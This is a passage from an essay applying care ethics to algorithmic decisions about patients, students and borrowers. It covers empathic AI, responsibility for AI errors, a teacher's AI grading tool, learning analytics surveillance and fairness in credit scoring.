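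A program that ranks patients at a rural clinic for referral to a distant hospital might give an elderly woman a moderate risk score and therefore a low priority. The practitioner knows that she is a widow, that her only caregiver is available for a short time, and that her family must negotiate and make sacrifices to pay for the journey. If she doesn't go now, she may never go. Mussie says that even if the score is medically correct, following it would leave a "moral residue", something important that a justifiable decision failed to honour.

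A practitioner may be allowed to overrule the program but feel unable to. Her managers may expect her to follow it, other staff may trust it more than her, and she may have no colleague to ask for a second opinion. Mussie points out that relying on the program is rational in these conditions, and therefore asks that practitioners have real authority to question and reject the output, and the training and institutional support to use that authority well.

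Bloom's worry about partial attention applies here too. If the practitioner moves the widow up the list, someone else moves down, perhaps a man whose family troubles the practitioner has never heard about. The clinic could ask every patient about travel and caregivers, which would be fairer than relying on what she happens to know about some of them.

According to Mussie, these problems are not unique to AI or to Africa, since doctors used guidelines and scoring systems long before machine learning. The problems are worse in many African settings because foreign companies train the models on data that underrepresent local patients, and the clinics have little capacity to audit or change the models. When a recommendation turns out badly, local staff have to explain it. This complicates the definition of relational displacement, in which responsibility moves away together with authority, because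 in Mussie's own cases local staff lose authority but still take the blame.

Mussie uses Ubuntu, a family of African moral theories often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons", to explain what the scores leave out. On this view, a recommendation should support the relationships in which a patient lives and makes decisions. Mussie acknowledges critics who think Ubuntu can romanticise the community and give too little weight to individual rights and dissent. Mussie and colleagues had already found this danger in medicine in Ethiopia, where relatives' involvement in decisions about older patients could outweigh both the patient's wishes and the practitioner's advice. A practitioner who knows the family well could be very attentive to the relatives and still fail the patient, a risk similar to the paternalism Tronto warns about.

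### Tired, distracted and absent clinicians

These arguments depend on a nurse who has time to notice what a patient leaves unsaid, but many patients never meet such a nurse. Kimani herself cites the World Health Organization's estimate that the world is short of 5.8 million nurses. For patients who would otherwise get no call after discharge, the alternative to an automated check-in is no check-in at all.

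In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues, including Paul Bloom, a critic of empathy, defended AI systems that express empathy. They had disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agreed that people benefit from feeling understood. In their informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire of expressing empathy, avoid strangers, favour one ethnic or religious group over another, or treat people unfairly for the sake of someone it had comforted. They add that people often disclose more to a machine because they fear its judgement less, which could matter to a patient who is ashamed of his drinking.

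They consider only how AI's words make people feel, and set aside whether it can really empathise. They also list serious risks. People may come to find human empathy disappointing by comparison or let their own capacity for it decline. A company could use the system to manipulate them, and unconditional support could encourage someone to behave badly. They consider it dishonest to let users think they are talking to a person.

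In *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron object that a critic of AI empathy compares real machines with ideal humans. Real friends, relatives and therapists are sometimes distracted and go through the motions. They also compare alarm about AI to early fears that the telephone would destroy intimacy. A reader commented on the essay that telephones connect two people, while most uses of AI to relieve loneliness replace one of them.

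The complaint about ideal humans applies to much of the philosophical writing on patients. An exhausted nurse with forty calls to make may notice less than a good language model would. Kimani partly anticipates this by accepting technology as a temporary measure where staff are scarce. But a shortage of millions of nurses will not end soon, and the temporary measure could last for a patient's entire old age. Care ethics seems to me too demanding if it requires the patient to do without the program while he waits for a nurse.

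Defenders of empathic AI leave open the question of who is responsible. If an overworked nurse misses a fever, the family can still question the nurse. People value empathy less when they believe AI was involved, and *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers the related explanation that human empathy leads them to expect closeness and commitment later. A nurse who says "ring me if it gets worse" has promised to answer. A program can show the patient the same words, but they mean something only if the hospital has assigned someone to take the call.

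### Who has to answer?

A person can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) applies several philosophical distinctions to medicine. David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects on their character. The person is answerable if they owe others an explanation, and accountable if others may demand an explanation or impose a penalty. Wagner uses "answerability" for both the explanation and the penalty.

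Maximilian Kiener argues that people are answerable for an outcome if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes neither, because he had no obligation to guard against breaking vases. On this view, a doctor who reasonably accepted a mistaken AI diagnosis may be blameless but still owe the patient an explanation.

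A hospital can meet Kiener's conditions too. It chose the program, decided how many nurses would review the calls and has a duty to protect its patients. Yet in much of the literature, responsibility falls first on the clinician. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, thirteen papers left responsibility with the clinician, while two pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design workflows increasingly influence the decision. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* assigns responsibility to both professionals and the institutions that deploy AI. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* notes that committees and review boards already make many high-risk decisions, so the picture of a lone doctor deferring to a machine is somewhat simplified.

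Patients may want a physician, and not only an institution, to be responsible for their care. A focus group participant in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in the study agreed that responsibility stayed with them, but were uneasy about answering for tools they did not control. A doctor interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* wondered how much of the blame for an AI's bad advice should fall on its developers when the doctor signs the orders.

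The most sensible arrangement divides responsibility between the hospital and a named person. Only the hospital can change the threshold, hire more nurses or stop using the program, so it should answer for those choices. The patient also needs a named person who can explain what happened and put it right. This person does not have to be at the bedside or approve every message. A hospital could print their name and number on each automated check-in, give them time to read the replies and let them bring a patient back without asking permission.

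A person can be answerable for a decision without being attentive to the patient it affects. An insurance reviewer who denies a treatment might sign the letter and defend the denial well, yet know nothing about the patient beyond his file.

### Redesigning AI with nurses and patients

If a hospital must answer for the systems it installs, it has reason to involve the people those systems affect. In *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, Dillard-Wright and Smith refuse to treat AI as either a saviour or a threat. They want nurses and patients to help shape it from the design stage onwards, as a "relational tool" that supports care instead of replacing nurses. In intensive care, for example, nurses could interpret and adjust a monitoring system's recommendations using what they know about the patient. Dillard-Wright and Smith also call for nurse-led ethics committees, open-source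 software and public oversight, and urge nurses to refuse AI-driven decisions that undermine care.

They would start by asking what problem the software is meant to solve. A program that assigns nurses to shifts could address a staff shortage or a manager's wish to spend less on staff, and the two call for different remedies. They also cite research in which checking outputs and overriding false alarms took up time that nurses could have spent with patients. A hospital that counts only the hours its software saves would miss this lost time.

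Mussie suggests a relational impact assessment, which a hospital would repeat after installing a system. It would check whether patients feel heard, whether staff can disagree with the system's output, whether relatives can take part without coercing the patient, and whether practitioners leave work distressed by needs they had to ignore. Some of the measures are ambiguous. If staff almost never override the system, it may be very accurate, or they may have given up challenging its output.

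Participation has limits too. Wagner warns that building ethics into the design can shift responsibility from caregivers to developers. Nurses and patients can also want different things, because nurses have jobs to protect, while a patient in a town without a nurse might gladly accept a program that does a nurse's work. A design group therefore needs patients who are free to disagree with the nurses.

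### Companies that speak of care

In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney worry that technology firms are claiming the moral authority of carers. They cite Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which says the company wants its model Claude to show genuine care for users' wellbeing, and an OpenAI policy document that recommends moving displaced workers into care and other human-centred jobs. They call it "care-washing" when such language disguises conduct that serves the company at its users' expense.

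One concern is that a chatbot's warm manner may lead vulnerable people to rely on it when the caring response would be to discourage them. AI products in clinics and care homes also collect data on how people move, speak and behave when they are ill, and companies can profit from that data. Governments may spend less on human caregivers because AI appears to meet the need. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green argues that people who give and receive care should help decide what "care" means.

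Green and colleagues ask whether the companies are sincere, but do not show that either document conceals particular misconduct. A company could publish the same sentence about wellbeing whether or not it was sincere, so better evidence would come from how its product behaves when a user is in crisis, whether it hands him over to a person who can help, and whether he can refuse to share his data. Green and colleagues want minimum standards and independent oversight, and are helping to develop such standards.

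In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) cautions that criticism of AI can also hide our responsibility for the values these systems embody. A hospital that buys a chatbot to comfort patients and then leaves the night desk unstaffed shares the blame with the company that sold it.

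## Applying the argument to students

Patients usually see a doctor because they know something is wrong, but a student who is falling behind may tell nobody, and her university may find out only when she fails or leaves. Learning analytics appeals to universities partly because it can point staff to such students earlier. Elsewhere in education, Wisconsin uses an algorithm to predict which pupils will drop out, England's exam regulator used one to set grades in 2020, and American colleges have tested algorithms that place new students in courses.

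Paul Prinsloo of the University of South Africa and Sharon Slade of the Open University in Britain developed one of the earliest ethical frameworks for learning analytics. Both universities teach mainly at a distance, so tutors there cannot look around a classroom and notice that a student is missing.

### From a prediction to an obligation

Prinsloo and Slade (2017), in *Ethics and Learning Analytics*, describe how their framework grew from six principles. Universities should treat learning analytics as a moral practice and ask what is right as well as what works. They should engage students as collaborators, remember that data describe a student only at one moment, accept that success has many causes, and be open about how they use the data. The sixth principle is that higher education must use data.

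This last principle is unusual. Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues (2023) observe in *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics* that ethical guidelines in the field deal mostly with procedures for managing data, and much less with the duty to act on the data. Prinsloo and Slade (2017), however, argued that a university that can predict failure acquires an obligation to do something about it.

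Suppose a model gives a first-year student a 70% chance of failing statistics. The university can no longer truthfully say that nobody knew she was in trouble. In Tronto's terms, it has noticed a need, and somebody must accept responsibility for it. If the sixth principle is right, the university cannot avoid that responsibility by switching the model off.

The obligation falls mainly on the university, because it decides how many advisers to employ. If an adviser receives forty alerts and has time to answer only five, the university may have wronged the other thirty-five students, but the adviser has not.

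It is less clear what the university must do. Sending an automatic email counts as acting and takes little effort, but the prediction does not show why the student is likely to fail. She may be ill, work nights or dislike the subject. If the university sends her to a tutor, it is acting on what Noddings calls an assumed need, when she might prefer to postpone the course. Someone has to ask her. A chatbot could do that, but she also needs a person with the authority to grant the postponement.

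### Why justice and care need each other

Prinsloo and Slade's framework combines an ethics of justice, which here means applying fair rules consistently, with an ethics of care. They think the two are in tension, and that this is useful because it makes a university examine what its analytics are for.

A university might offer tutoring to every student whose estimated risk exceeds 60%. This rule is impartial, but a model that counts log-ins may overestimate the risk for a nurse who works nights and downloads all her course materials on Sunday, and underestimate it for a student who logs in every day but understands nothing. Justice alone gives staff no reason to check the score against a student's circumstances. If staff relied on care alone, they might give their time to the students whose troubles they happened to hear about, and the rest would have no rule to appeal to.

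A shortage of money makes the conflict sharper. Prinsloo and Slade borrow the word "triage" from medicine, where staff with too few resources sort patients to decide whom to treat first. They want any such sorting to respect students' autonomy, serve their interests and distribute support fairly, which includes recognising that demographic characteristics have affected who gets help.

Triage also requires estimating both how likely a student is to fail and how much support would reduce that risk. A model that predicts failure provides only the first estimate. A student with a 95% risk may already have accepted a job elsewhere, while one with a 50% risk might pass after two hours of help with fractions. Advisers who follow the risk score may therefore spend their time where it does little good. Following the expected benefit instead may mean abandoning the students in the deepest trouble,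 which a care ethicist would find hard to accept. Justice and care leave the university with this choice, but together they require it to choose openly and explain its decision to the students who get less support.

### Who is vulnerable, and to what?

Prinsloo and Slade (2016), in *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*, argue that universities have a fiduciary duty to students, which means roughly that they are entrusted with students' interests and must put those interests first. The university knows what data it collects and how it uses them, while most students know little about either. It also awards the degree that most students badly want. Universities can also be vulnerable, for example when they lose income because students leave, but the paper concentrates on students.

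Learning analytics can add to a student's vulnerability. *Ethics of Care and Students' Stigmatization by Learning Analytics* (Doty and Kravchenko, 2022) uses care ethics to examine how analytics can stigmatize students. A lecturer who sees "at risk" beside a student's name may start to expect less of her and stop asking her questions, and she may not know why.

Prinsloo and Slade think a consent form that only lets students opt in or out leaves too much unsettled about privacy, vulnerability and agency. They want students to move from "quantified selves" to "qualified selves", which roughly means that students would help decide what the numbers about them mean instead of only being described by others with numbers.

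Prinsloo and Slade have also proposed requirements for a student-centred system. Students should know what data the university collects, make informed choices about it and keep their records accurate. The tracking must not harm their progress. Staff should validate the algorithms often, and the output should be open to "(potential) human review" and correction. The word "potential" makes this weaker than a human in the loop, since a university could satisfy it by reviewing a prediction only when a student complains. Prinsloo and Slade also describe a stricter position, which Engelfriet and colleagues drew from Dutch data protection law in 2015. On that view, an algorithm may at most alert staff to a student's behaviour, students may appeal, and the university cannot pass its responsibility on to the company that wrote the software.

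### Grades that do not translate

An admissions office has even less contact with the people it judges. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin use admissions to show how the same rule can treat people unequally. They write that only one student in twenty gets the highest grade in Spain, whereas some other countries let more students reach it. In a class of twenty, the second-best Spanish student would get the second-highest grade, while the fifth-best student in another country may get the highest. Software that treats the two countries' top grades as equivalent would then rank the fifth-best student above the second-best.

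A statistician could fix this fault without meeting any applicant, by comparing students' class ranks instead of their grades. This part of the example is therefore a stronger reason to test the software on foreign applicants than to have a person read each file.

Other cases are harder to fix. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin describe a student whose grades are lower because she looks after children, grandparents or a sick parent. Another has an attention deficit disorder that affects his work in some subjects but not in others, so his average hides his strengths. A third went to a school with poor teaching and few supplies. The university could add a box for family duties to its form, but a ticked box would not show how much those duties had lowered an applicant's grades. An admissions officer could ask the applicant what her marks were before her father fell ill.

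Discretion has its own problems. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin say that students who come through such circumstances have courage and determination. Many do, but an officer who assumes it of every applicant from a poor district is applying another uniform rule. Applicants also differ in how well they tell their stories. One whose parents pay for an admissions coach will know to mention her grandmother, while another may think it has nothing to do with the university. The fairest arrangement is probably to ask every applicant the same question about their circumstances and have someone with discretion read the answers.

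### What a teacher adds to a grade

Teachers know their students better than admissions officers do, so the case for relying on their judgement should be stronger. *The implications of Nel Noddings' ethics of care for fostering teacher-student relationships* (2025) applies Noddings's theory to universities. On this account, teachers are responsible for students' emotional and intellectual needs, and have to anticipate those needs and consider several points of view.

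Two students might each get 55% on the same test, one because she misunderstood a single idea and the other because he had not slept. A teacher who knows them would write different comments and offer different help, but would have much less reason to give them different marks. Noddings's theory therefore supports teachers' judgement about feedback and help more clearly than their discretion over marks, where students can reasonably expect equal work to earn equal credit.

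In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), who teaches engineering at a school in the United States, describes what happened when software took over the feedback. In 2024 he returned from accompanying two field trips on consecutive days to about 450 ungraded assignments. He had previously dealt with such backlogs by marking each piece "credit" or "no credit", so nobody told students when they were practising something wrongly. He built a tool that graded designs, code and photographs of physical work against his rubric and could return the grade and a comment to the student before he had seen them.

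A student came up to Swanson, happy about an encouraging comment that had led the student to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson had neither written nor read the comment. It was accurate, and at first he could not say what was wrong. He decided that students should not receive a judgement as their teacher's if the teacher had not made it. In April 2026 he removed the automatic return. The AI still drafts every grade and comment, but Swanson now checks each one and can edit or reject it before the student sees it.

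The student went back to his project with new energy, which is the sort of response Noddings takes as a sign that care has reached someone. That was his half of the relation, but the other half was missing because his teacher had not looked at his work and did not know he needed encouragement. If Swanson had told the class that a machine wrote the comments, he would have cleared up the misunderstanding, but he still would not have paid the student any attention.

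A critic could answer that the comment worked, since under the old system the student would have got a tick and learned nothing. Swanson's solution keeps the comments but takes up his time, and he says that review cannot mean glancing at a score and clicking approve. Reviewing 450 assignments would take him seven and a half hours at one minute each, or 75 minutes at ten seconds each, but he could hardly check a schematic against a rubric in ten seconds. He says the process is still fast but doesn't say how long he spends on each piece.

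The tool has sometimes deducted points because a screenshot cut off part of the page or the writing was too faint. The students complained, and Swanson restored the points. He does not say whether this happened before or after he began reviewing everything. If it happened afterwards, he missed the mistakes too. He noticed that students who would not tell him to his face that he got a grade wrong will readily tell him that the AI did. Care ethicists want the person affected to be able to answer back. Having the AI draft the grades made that easier, and it helped that Swanson was in the room and could change them.

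Swanson built the tool himself, and his evidence comes from his own classroom. *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 teachers in a large American school district in spring 2025. The district had encouraged them to use generative AI but had no formal policy for its use in classrooms. Many teachers welcomed relief from an exhausting job. One middle-school teacher compared the job to an 80-hour week and said so much grading and planning kept her from being at her best with the children. Another said AI had greatly reduced her stress.

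The teachers also worried about what they might be giving up. A high-school teacher asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" She had noticed her principal's messages change when he began to write them with AI. Another teacher's pupil found some questions "weirdly worded" and asked whether ChatGPT had written them. Several teachers insisted on reviewing whatever the AI produced. One social studies teacher used it to start tests and feedback, but told the interviewers that you need to edit the result and "grade the writing yourself". The same teacher planned to have an AI avatar present lessons when the teacher was absent, so some teachers accept uses of AI that Noddings might reject.

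The district's director of educational technology sent out the invitations, and most of the teachers who took part had tried several AI tools, so teachers who refuse to use AI may be missing from the sample. The interviews also record what teachers say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. A teacher who believes in checking every comment may still approve some unread when working late at night.

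Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* that generative AI now influences teachers' decisions as well as students' learning, so both groups' agency needs protection. Swanson's dashboard protects his authority over the grade. It is harder to tell whether it protects his independent judgement, because he sees the AI's assessment before forming his own.

### Watching students for their own good

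Care ethics may make it too easy for a university to justify spying on its students. Good care begins with noticing, and a university can always notice more if it collects more data. A research brief from the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) describes universities that use predictions and targeted messages to mould students' behaviour, and mentions chips in student ID cards. Students are mostly unaware of these techniques and cannot withdraw from the university's network, so they have little power to contest what it does.

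The obligation to act makes the problem worse. Suppose a university learns from card records that a student has stopped going to the dining hall. She may be depressed, or she may be eating with a new partner. The university is now obliged to find out why she stopped, and data on her movements at night would help. Each discovery gives it a reason, based on care, to look for more. The principle that it must use data seems to rule out stopping.

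Care ethicists can reply that caring for someone takes more than watching them. Noddings's carer begins by listening, and Tronto treats it as a warning sign when an institution decides what people need without consulting them. *Recentring students in learning analytics* draws on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wanted students to take an active part in making knowledge, to argue that students should help collect and interpret their own data. Excluding them may make them more vulnerable and reinforce stereotypes. If staff asked students what "engagement" looks like, one might explain that she prints everything out, so the system does not record her reading.

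The Open University tried some of this when it prepared its 2014 policy on student data, consulting 50 students over three weeks. Prinsloo and Slade report that the students' main concern was whether they could actively give or refuse consent. The university called students active agents in the finished policy and warned staff against stereotyping them. But it treated enrolment as consent and made no provision for opting out.

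By the standard of responsiveness, this was at best half a success, because the university listened but left the main concern largely unmet. It may have had a caring reason, since the students who opt out might include some of those who most need a call. But a university can give that reason for refusing any student who asks it to stop. Noteboom notes in *Everyday datafication and higher education* (2024) that learning analytics is presented as a way to support students' agency. A policy that leaves students no way to refuse does little to support it.

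The reply answers the objection about paternalism better than the one about surveillance. An adviser who listens may learn that a student does not want tutoring, and then leave her alone. But the university has already watched her by the time they talk, and the conversation cannot restore the privacy she wanted. Universities therefore need to limit the data they collect from the start. One reasonable limit is to collect only what a good tutor would notice while teaching, such as missed assignments and falling marks, and not records of students' meals or movements at night. Students who refuse further tracking should still be able to get help by asking for it.

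### A tutor with three hundred students

Even a tutor who wants to listen may not have time. A tutor with 300 students and ten hours a week for individual contact would have 120 hours over a twelve-week term, or 24 minutes per student if she divided the time equally. This might be enough to learn that a student is unhappy, but not to do much about it.

Suppose 60 of the students are going to fail. If the tutor picked 60 students at random and gave each two hours, she could expect to reach 12 of those who needed her. If a model picked 60 and was right about 36, she would reach three times as many. She would still miss the other 24, whom the model had labelled safe, and if she relied entirely on the model, she might never speak to them.

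She could give every student some attention by asking all 300 one question early in the term, such as what might make the course difficult for them. Reading the answers at a minute each would take five hours. She would still have almost two hours for each of 60 students, and could replace some of the students the model chose with others who had told her they were in trouble. Some students would not answer, and the model might help her decide which of them to follow up with.

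Software could also give the tutor more time. Swanson hopes to spend the time he saves on better lessons and feedback, and says that part of a teacher's job is to notice the student who is quieter than usual. But teachers do not fully control how the time they save is used. If a university responds to faster marking by giving the tutor 400 students instead of 300, her average contact time per student falls from 24 minutes to 18.

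## Applying the argument to borrowers and people in financial difficulty

Lending is the hardest of the three domains for care ethics because a lender exists to earn money from the people it makes decisions about, whereas hospitals and universities exist partly to help them. There is also less relevant research, because most work that applies care ethics to finance concerns the general design of products such as savings accounts, payday loans and mobile banking. Very little concerns how a lender should decide whether to give a particular person a loan, or whether a human should take part in the decision.

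### Care in the design of financial products

The systematic review by Mung and colleagues shows this pattern. They searched for English-language work from 2010 to 2025 on how financial firms consider ethics and vulnerable customers when they create or change a product. After removing duplicates, they had 476 records. They excluded 125 from unranked or low-ranked journals, 215 after reading the abstracts and 96 after reading the full texts. The remaining 40 were 34 academic articles and six reports from outside academic journals. Of these 40, 24 were empirical and 16 were conceptual.

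The reviewers labelled the topics in each paper and then interpreted the labels using Tronto's five elements of care.

| Element | What firms can do | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentiveness | Involve customers in designing and testing products | Standard customer profiles that miss illness, job loss or separation |
| Responsibility | Have a committee check each product for risks, and keep monitoring it after launch | The cost, and managers' duty to shareholders |
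| Competence | Make products that people can use without coming to harm | Pressure to launch quickly, and head-office policies that frontline staff do not carry out |
| Responsiveness | Change products after feedback, and defer repayments in hardship | Firms that wait for a crisis or a regulator, and staff who keep their worries to themselves |
| Solidarity | Design products with customers, as some cooperative banks do | Consultation that serves the brand more than the customer |

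The sorting is rather loose; "inclusive marketing", for example, counts as competence. The review shows that writers on finance discuss many things a care theorist would recognise, but not that firms that follow Tronto treat people better.

One of its few figures on outcomes comes from a project at the Bank of Baroda in India, where staff asked women what they wanted from a small savings scheme. Deposits rose by 36% among the women who took part and by 23% in a control group. This is encouraging, but saving more benefits both the bank and the customer, which may not be true of borrowing more.

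The review makes only a few remarks about individual credit decisions: standard measures can miss local knowledge about a borrower, lenders can explain refusals better, and deferring repayments can reduce distress. It does not establish that borrowers need a human loan officer, and Mung and colleagues list as a question for future research whether "human interaction at key decision points" helps customers avoid harm. They also found little evidence on whether care-based products improve vulnerable customers' finances, and few studies that followed customers over time.

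### A definition of vulnerability that includes the firm

British lenders have to consider vulnerability whatever they think of care ethics. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) uses the definition that Mung and colleagues borrow, in which a vulnerable customer is someone whose circumstances put them at greater risk, "particularly when a firm is not acting with appropriate levels of care". Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the firm's conduct, but the word "particularly" means that a customer can be vulnerable even when the firm behaves well.

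The FCA once proposed a new definition of vulnerability without that part, according to *FCA to keep existing definition of vulnerability*, a trade press article in Credit Strategy. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, was among those who warned that the change could shift attention from what firms do to what is wrong with their customers, and the FCA kept the old wording.

The FCA describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk. The risk rises with poor health, life events such as a new caring responsibility, low resilience to shocks, and low capability, such as poor numeracy. In October 2020, during the pandemic, 53% of British adults had at least one of these characteristics. Brown (2019), in *Un-boxing vulnerability in protection of the credit consumer*, thinks policymakers still sort people into categories. She prefers the legal theorist Martha Fineman's view that everyone is always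 vulnerable, because we all have bodies and depend on institutions. Brown may be right philosophically, but a bank with few advisers still has to decide which customers to call first.

Categories of vulnerability become riskier when a lender builds them into software. In *Opportunities for digital banking*, Elliott, Copilah-Ali and Ng urge firms to reflect on their assumptions about vulnerability when they train algorithms that determine access to financial products. Suppose a bank records that a customer's husband has just died. It could use the record to offer her more time, or its model could learn to refuse recently widowed customers.

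Firms do not have to follow the specific actions in the guidance, but they must treat customers fairly. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has also required them to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) explains what this involves. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm through the design of their products, give support that meets customers' needs, and find out whether any group is doing worse than others. They must also add "appropriate friction" where it reduces the risk of harm, which might mean a pause before someone confirms a loan.

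A care theorist would recognise attentiveness and responsiveness in these duties. But the duties concern what customers receive, and a firm could meet many of them with software.

The FCA's evidence suggests that firms still need to improve how they treat vulnerable customers. Most of the 29 firms whose monitoring it examined could not show that they tracked outcomes for these customers effectively. In a survey of 1,500 consumers, only four in ten of those with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial firm about their circumstances. Of those who had, 57% felt that the firm cared. If both figures are right, fewer than one in four vulnerable customers had spoken up and felt cared for. Human contact did not guarantee flexibility either, since staff told one customer to visit a branch to prove their identity when this was not feasible. The FCA nevertheless decided in *Firms' treatment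 of customers in vulnerable circumstances* to leave the guidance unchanged, because firms and consumer groups still found it useful.

### What lenders mean by fairness

Lenders elsewhere often face weaker rules. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 people who run, fund, study or build apps that lend money in low- and middle-income countries. With the user's permission, the apps collect data from their phone, which a model uses to predict whether they will repay. The loans tend to be small and short-term, with high interest rates.

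All but one of the lenders insisted that they were fair, but most had no method for checking. Many reasoned that a model that is not given an applicant's gender cannot discriminate by gender, although it can do so indirectly, through facts such as whether she has a formal job. Others thought their lending was fair because anyone with a smartphone could apply, or because it reached people whom banks had ignored.

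A chief executive in California equated fairness with accuracy. Women in his markets have less money on average, so he thought lower scores for them would be correct, even though the scores reflected inequality. Only one interviewee described a measure of fairness that her company used. She compared the lender's profit margins across groups with different levels of risk, and thought it unfair to earn more from a group than its risk justified. None of the interviewees defined fairness as giving men and women the same chance of a loan.

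The researcher invited more than 160 people, and 60% of those who agreed worked in the United States. Only one was in Kenya, where such apps are common. The interviews show how some lenders think, but they did not include borrowers.

Smith (2025) reports that fintech companies observe that women are better at repaying, yet see the reasons for gender gaps in lending as outside their responsibility. Profit can explain why a good repayment record does not always help. Suppose a woman borrows $50 for a fee of $5, with a 1% chance of default, and a man borrows $500 for a fee of $50, with a 5% chance. If each loan costs $3 to service and the lender loses the whole sum in a default, it can expect to make about $1.45 from her and $19.50 from him. A model that ranks customers by expected profit will place the man higher, although he is five times as likely to default.

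The interviewer proposes a feminist alternative with two parts. Lenders should let the communities they serve help define what is fair, and judge results by whether old patterns of exclusion are reduced. For example, a lender might stop considering formal employment when deciding on a $20 loan, because it reflects gender roles more than ability to repay. The two parts can conflict, since a community might prefer as many loans as possible even if most go to men.

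Care ethics appears in the second part, where the interviewer cites Tronto in support of flexible repayment schedules, help with saving, access through basic phones and partnerships with charities. The rest of the proposal draws on feminist theories of knowledge and injustice, and someone who had never heard of care ethics could accept it. Care ethics contributes more to the support the lender offers borrowers than to the definition of a fair score.

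### Lenders are not carers

Lenders who decline to correct society's inequalities have a point that care ethicists need to answer. A lender and an applicant are usually strangers. The applicant wants money, the lender wants interest, and an applicant who dislikes the terms can try another lender. Mung and colleagues acknowledge that managers have a duty to shareholders. By Noddings's standard, nobody has a caring relation with an online form, and a bank that pretends otherwise may be care-washing. A lender that forgave debts out of kindness would also have to charge its other borrowers more or go out of business.

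Care ethicists can reply that borrowers depend on lenders. Brown points out that it is difficult or even impossible to hold down a job or find housing without access to banking. An applicant who needs a car to get to work cannot easily do without credit. But her need does not show who should meet it. We do not usually expect a grocer to feed a hungry customer for nothing, and may think that the state should help instead. Dependence is a better argument once the lender has made the loan. If the borrower falls ill in March, only her lender can postpone her April payment.

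Another reply appeals to power. An article on the morality of debt, published by the IMF, warns that lenders can use detailed personal data to target the most vulnerable people with unfavourable offers and to pursue poor borrowers more aggressively. Brown describes a subtler problem, that easy credit lets lenders profit from people's impulsiveness. These are good reasons for a duty not to exploit borrowers. But one can defend that duty without mentioning care, and the IMF article treats the problem largely as one of fairness.

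Care ethics adds a duty to find out how borrowers are coping, since a lender can be honest with a borrower and never learn that she skips meals to make her repayments. If the FCA's definition is right, the lender also cannot treat her vulnerability as simply a fact about her, because its conduct affects how likely she is to come to harm.

The argument from role responsibility starts from the fact that nurses are paid too, so earning money from someone does not rule out caring for them. But a nurse's job is to meet the patient's needs, while an underwriter's is to limit the lender's losses. Rules can change a job, though. A British lender accepts the Consumer Duty when it enters the market, and its staff have to carry it out. Where no such rule exists, the argument is much weaker, because a care ethicist would have to show that society ought to give lenders this responsibility instead of assuming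 that they already have it.

Some writers add that care is profitable in the long run. Mung and colleagues cite Schumacher and Wasieleski, who argue that profit and ethics seem opposed only to people who take a short-term view. This may be true of a bank that wants to keep its customers' trust. But the argument does not help a borrower who pays on time by leaving the heating off, because the bank profits from her as long as she can keep doing so.

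The objection therefore defeats the claim that a lender should behave like a nurse, but not the more limited claim that a lender should find out whether its loan is likely to hurt the borrower and should help when no one else can. This responsibility falls mainly on the firm, because an underwriter cannot offer a cheaper loan if her employer does not sell one.

### When care means saying no

A caring lender does not necessarily approve more loans. Brown describes how credit that people cannot afford can drain their income and lead them to default, after which only expensive or illegal lenders will deal with them. Some lose their homes or see their families break up. The Californian chief executive similarly said that lending was a poor way to correct inequality. He is right that an unaffordable loan does not help a poor woman, but this does not excuse a lender that turns away women who would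 repay.

Brown wrote in 2019 that British rules required lenders to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, essentially to establish that she could pay without becoming overburdened. A care ethicist can support such a rule even when it disappoints an applicant who is desperate for the money.

Refusing too many applicants also does harm. The IMF article cites estimates that nearly 10% of people in Britain and 15% in the United States have little or no credit history and lack access to affordable credit. Better models could identify which of them would repay. Mung and colleagues warn that attentive firms may become paternalistic, as a lender would if it turned down every bereaved applicant for her own good. An underwriter could instead ask the widow whether her pension covers the payments.

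Lenders decide the terms of a loan as well as whether to grant it, and the terms affect whether the borrower can afford it. Suppose two people each borrow £1,000, to be repaid with interest in one sum a year later. The lender charges one of them 20% and the other, who has a higher risk score, 60%. The second must repay £1,600 instead of £1,200. If she defaults, the model's prediction will appear to have been right, although she might have managed £1,200. If the lender cared what happened to her, the people who design its products would test whether she could have repaid a smaller or cheaper loan.

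### After a refusal or a missed payment

Noddings allows a carer to refuse a request as long as she keeps communication open. A lender does not do this by sending an applicant a letter saying that her score was too low. Mung and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the lender might say that it would have approved the loan if her credit card balance had been £500 lower. Software can produce such explanations, but they help only if the applicant can act on them. Telling a cleaner that she would have qualified with another £8,000 a year is accurate but does not help her, because she cannot easily raise her income by that much.

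She also needs to be able to contact someone who can reopen the decision if the file is wrong or leaves out something important, such as a job that starts on Monday. If the answer is still no, the lender can tell her where to get free debt advice or whether she might be eligible for government help. This costs little and does not require the lender to take on a risk it cannot afford.

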